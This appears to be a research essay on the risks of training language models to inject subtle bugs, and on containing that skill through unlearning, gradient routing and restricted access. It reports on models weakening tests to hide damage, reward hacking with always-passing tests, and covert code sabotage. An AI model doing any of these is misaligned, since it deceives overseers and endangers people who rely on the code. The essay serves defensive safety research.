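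### The defensive case for injected bugs

Human and automated reviewers get better at finding flaws by practicing on code where someone already knows the flaw's location. Few cases of real sabotage are known, but injected bugs can provide this practice because each comes with the original code, the exact change and usually a test that exposes it. Mutation testing and Meta's ACH already use injected bugs to improve tests, and the same approach could improve reviewers.

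In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to introduce subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They could test their bugs on an existing critic, and were asked to make sure it missed each one at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and used its predictions as the reward for CriticGPT.

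The planted bugs made the ratings more dependable. A contractor who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique has found it, whereas contractors often disagreed about which critique of an unaltered program was better. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics were much worse at finding planted bugs and also worse at finding ChatGPT's own mistakes.

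The benefit extended beyond code. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them unrelated to programming, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% includes only answers it had objected to. Still, CriticGPT had evidently learned from planted bugs to notice some flaws that nobody had pointed out.

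CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it made fewer false reports than it made alone, and wrote more thorough reviews than unaided contractors. The programs were short, and the planted bugs were quite different from models' natural mistakes. McAleese and colleagues suggested that training models to insert subtle, realistic problems might fix this mismatch, but left it to future work. Teams now train similar bug injectors, though mostly to improve code repair rather than review.

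It is much less certain that repair practice has the same effect. CriticGPT was trained to find flaws without being told where they were, whereas the solver in Self-play SWE-RL starts with tests that expose the bug. The solver also never has to recognize a correct program and leave it alone, although most changes a reviewer reads contain no sabotage. A model with only this training might miss a flaw when no failing test exposes it, or it might flag every change as suspicious.

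Rewarding repairs that pass tests can also teach a model to hide symptoms. Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents, both based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. Human reviewers read the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others broke something the tests didn't cover. The agents are old, and the best teams in the competition did better, with about 80% of their patches correct. But a solver rewarded for passing tests hasn't necessarily learned to recognize the flaw.

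Skill at repairing code should carry over somewhat to reviewing it, because both require working out what the code does and how that differs from what it should do. But *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* found that models often miss bugs they could repair, so the carry-over seems limited, at least without practice at noticing bugs.

Researchers could easily test this question by giving a model the same mix of honest and bugged patches before and after self-play, without the tests that expose the bugs, and asking which patches are faulty. They would need to count false alarms as well as bugs caught, because a model that simply flagged more patches would also catch more bugs. The teams that train by self-play have so far published repair scores but no results of this kind.

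To improve its reviewers, a company could also train them directly on such a mixture, as Pahwa and colleagues did. But the most useful bugs for this training would pass the tests and look like ordinary work, so a model trained to inject them would learn much of what a saboteur needs.

Defenders don't necessarily need a model trained to inject bugs. People made the bugs for CriticGPT, and strong models can already write hidden flaws on request without special training. Bugs from these sources may be more expensive or less varied than a trained injector's, but nobody has shown how much reviewers would lose by relying on them. Defenders have a good reason to plant bugs, but the case for training a model to do it is weaker until someone measures that loss.

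## Containing bug-injection skill

Some companies will train models to inject bugs anyway, if only because published results show that it can improve bug repair. Wei and colleagues address the danger in two sentences of their paper's impact statement, where they warn that people could misuse the ability to inject bugs and call for careful sandboxing, responsible deployment and adherence to ethical guidelines.

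A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. In self-play, it holds the broken copy of each project, so the injected bugs don't reach software that people use, and the training software can delete the copy afterwards. But training also changes the model's parameters, which have to leave the sandbox because they are what the developer wants. Even with perfect sandboxing, the finished model would keep everything it had learned by injecting bugs. That problem falls under "responsible deployment", but the statement doesn't explain what that involves.

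### Keeping injection out of the finished model

The most dependable precaution is never to reward the finished model for injecting bugs. One way is to use bugs that arise by accident, as Sonwane and colleagues did when they had a model add features and kept the changes that broke something. Nobody asks the model for a bug, so the training doesn't reward an intention to cause one. The main drawback is that these bugs become rarer as models get better at adding features. The precaution also fails if a company starts rewarding the model for breaking things, since that would train it to inject bugs.

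Another way to contain the skill is to let the model inject bugs on request but train it only on the repairs. The bugs would keep changing as the model became a better programmer. Wei and colleagues' repair-only version came close to this, but it trained on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs. In *Absolute Zero*, the system that sets itself reasoning tasks, leaving the task-setting role untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. If the drop were as small for software repair, there would be little reason to reward bug injection.

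A company can also train the injector as a separate model, as Liang and colleagues did, and then delete it or keep it in-house. Their student model never practised injection, but it improved on software issues and went from 11.0% to 17.2% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that weren't part of the training. Help from the stronger teacher model probably explains some of the improvement.

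One drawback of separation is that the developer has to train two models and protect both from theft. Another is that the injector loses the benefit of repair practice, which Wei and colleagues think helps a shared model keep its bugs suited to what it can currently repair. Deleting the injector also protects less than it may seem to. Liang and colleagues needed only a short round of training on reversed repairs to get a working injector, so anyone with a collection of repairs could make another. The student may also have learned something about injection from the many injected bugs it has seen and the tests that expose them.

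None of this is possible with a shared model. The two roles in Self-play SWE-RL differ only in their instructions, so anyone who receives the solver also has the injector. Withholding the injection instructions wouldn't help much, because a user can write new ones.

### Limiting self-play

Wei and colleagues advise developers to base bugs on varied, real code and to stop self-play early, but this advice is meant to keep the training useful, not to prevent misuse. They also recommend keeping the injector close to the strategy in its original instructions. Their runs lasted 150 updates and used about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

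One of the failures they want to prevent is relevant to sabotage. An injector with "tunnel vision" would settle on one kind of bug and hide it with more and more obfuscation to keep it hard as the solver improved. It would become skilled at concealing that kind of bug, but it would probably make a poor saboteur, since reviewers learn to recognise a repeated trick and obfuscated code attracts attention. A developer still has good reason to stop training before this happens, though stopping early would sacrifice some repair skill, because the model kept improving throughout the runs.

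Basing bugs on real code is harder to count as a safeguard, because it replaces the strangest bugs with ones that look more like ordinary human error, which is what a saboteur wants.

### Removing a skill after training

If a model has already learned to inject bugs, its developer could try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability. One method, called MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in text on an unwanted subject. It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped showing it, so researchers train it briefly on that subject again to see how quickly the ability returns.

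Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models with 800 million parameters. The models had learned from general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four specialized subjects, including cybersecurity and virology. MaxEnt made them much worse at the subjects chosen for removal. Training them on 512 passages about a removed subject then restored most of the lost performance. Those passages held roughly half a million tokens, about an eightieth of what the models had first seen on the subject.

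### Confining a skill to removable parts

Gradient routing starts earlier, during training, by directing what a model learns about an unwanted subject into particular parameters that the developer can delete later. In Roland and colleagues' version, each layer has a small extra module for each special subject. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module always changes, while the shared parameters change only about half the time. Switching the module off afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

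This worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the ability was about as hard to restore. It took far less compute than training a separate model for each combination of subjects. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is still small. An earlier paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), tested a related form of routing on biology knowledge. Relearning that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after RMU, a common unlearning method.

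"Removed" is a relative term here, though. Roland and colleagues measure what remains by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to do as well on the subject ÷ its full training.

When only half of the training text had subject labels, the model left after removal scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, meaning it predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Leaving out the labelled text was less effective, scoring 0.85, because the model still learned from the unlabelled half. Some of what remains is general knowledge of language rather than expertise. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore a skill even in a model that never trained on the subject.

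Their method applies to a model's first, general training, and they don't know how well the separation survives later stages. Models practice injecting bugs in one of those later stages, reinforcement learning. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted routing to that stage to remove reward hacking. They froze the original model and added two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flagged attempts in which it detected cheating, and the flag determined which set learned from the attempt.

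| Attempt | Parameters to keep | Parameters to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags cheating | Don't change | Change, with double weight |
| Monitor flags nothing | Change | Change |
| Separate task that allows no cheating | Change | Switched off |

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved number puzzles and wrote both a solution and a test for it. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, which the monitor caught, or by dropping one of the test's conditions, which the monitor missed. Both resemble test weakening. When Ward and colleagues simply penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to dropping the condition, in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, it cheated openly in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the team deleted the second set of parameters, all cheating fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate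 was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

A second experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate records of coding agents, half of which showed cheating. When instructed to cheat, the routed model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on the honest records cheated on roughly 30%. This was a single training run, but the result is relevant to misuse, where someone asks for the bad behaviour.

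Self-play looks well suited to routing in one respect. The hard part for Ward and colleagues was that their monitor missed some of the cheating. The software that runs self-play always tracks which role the model is playing, so it could send everything learned from injection to the removable parameters without a monitor.

Routing can put useful skills in the parameters that the developer deletes, and it often left models worse at the intended task than penalties did. The main experiments also measured how often a model cheated, not how quickly further training would bring the cheating back. Frequency is the right measure for a bad habit, but the speed of relearning matters more for a skill that somebody may want to recover, and the evidence on that speed comes from subjects like biology.

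### Whether repair would survive the removal

Bug-injection skill is harder to contain than knowledge of virology, which is fairly easy to target because it has its own vocabulary and literature. Injecting a bug involves the same files, tests and commands as repairing one, and reversing a repair patch injects a bug.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes why such overlap is a problem. Harmless and harmful requests in a technical field use the same terms, so a model represents them similarly in its early and middle layers and separates them mostly in the later ones. Unlearning methods that protect general abilities, such as trivia or common coding, can still damage the harmless skills closest to the harmful one. A developer who removed bug injection and then checked only general coding scores might therefore miss a drop in bug repair.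 Roland and colleagues accept that when two skills overlap enough, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

Injection and repair differ somewhat, since training on injection alone made Wei and colleagues' model worse at repair. Wei and colleagues write that an injector learns to identify passing tests, break functions in meaningful ways, and weaken tests to hide the damage. Repair also requires the first skill, as well as the ability to predict what a change will do, which the second depends on. Weakening tests to hide a bug has hardly any honest use, and Ward and colleagues have already removed something similar from a model that solves puzzles.

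It may be possible to remove a model's habits of concealment while leaving its understanding of programs intact. But I expect that removing its ability to cause a chosen effect in a program would also remove some of its skill at repairing code.

Researchers could check the removal of bug-injection skill by running sabotage tests and repair benchmarks before and after it, then again after retraining the model on a few injected bugs. Even complete success would remove only what practice had added, leaving the ability strong models already have to write hidden flaws without special training.

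### Open weights and restricted access

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or "weights", anyone can download them, keep them and train them further, so any removal of the bug-injection skill has to withstand retraining. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the risky modules before release, which is safer than unlearning because the deleted parameters aren't in the download. Outsiders could still teach the model the skill again.

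Withholding a trained injector doesn't keep the method secret. Wei and colleagues started from a public version of Code World Model and described their training in detail. Repeating it at full scale would take hundreds of expensive processors, which rules out most individuals but not a well-funded group. Smaller efforts, such as the Amazon group's training of code attackers, need only a few processors.

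A company that keeps the weights and sells access has more options. It can refuse requests, suspend customers or withdraw the model. If the injection skill were in a removable module, the company could also enable that module only for customers who need it, such as a team that plants bugs to test its reviewers.

Restricting customers' access doesn't affect the company's own agents, which work on its code every day. The company would also have to switch the module off internally, except when generating bugs for training.

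### What the risk reports cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe, one of which is code backdoors that help future misaligned models. Anthropic considered such harm very unlikely if people closely review and revise a model's work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight. Its safeguards were internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals. These can prevent or detect sabotage, but they don't remove a model's ability to carry it out.

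By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The safeguards include sandboxing during training, review of code changes, and protection of the weights against theft.

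In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore examine Anthropic's argument but not check it against the company's data. They began before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, but none altered the review's conclusions.

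Training models to hide flaws in code could weaken Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a developer considers a model safe partly because it can't sabotage code well, the developer needs to know whether any of the model's training teaches that skill.

Outsiders usually can't find out whether a developer has trained a model to inject bugs. The clearest public account of a large developer doing this is still the paper by Wei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, and it describes an experiment rather than a product. Independent evaluators are better placed to ask. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the agents they use internally. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),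 published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. An evaluator with that kind of access could ask whether a model had practised injecting bugs, whether the reward depended on concealment, and what happened to that model afterwards.
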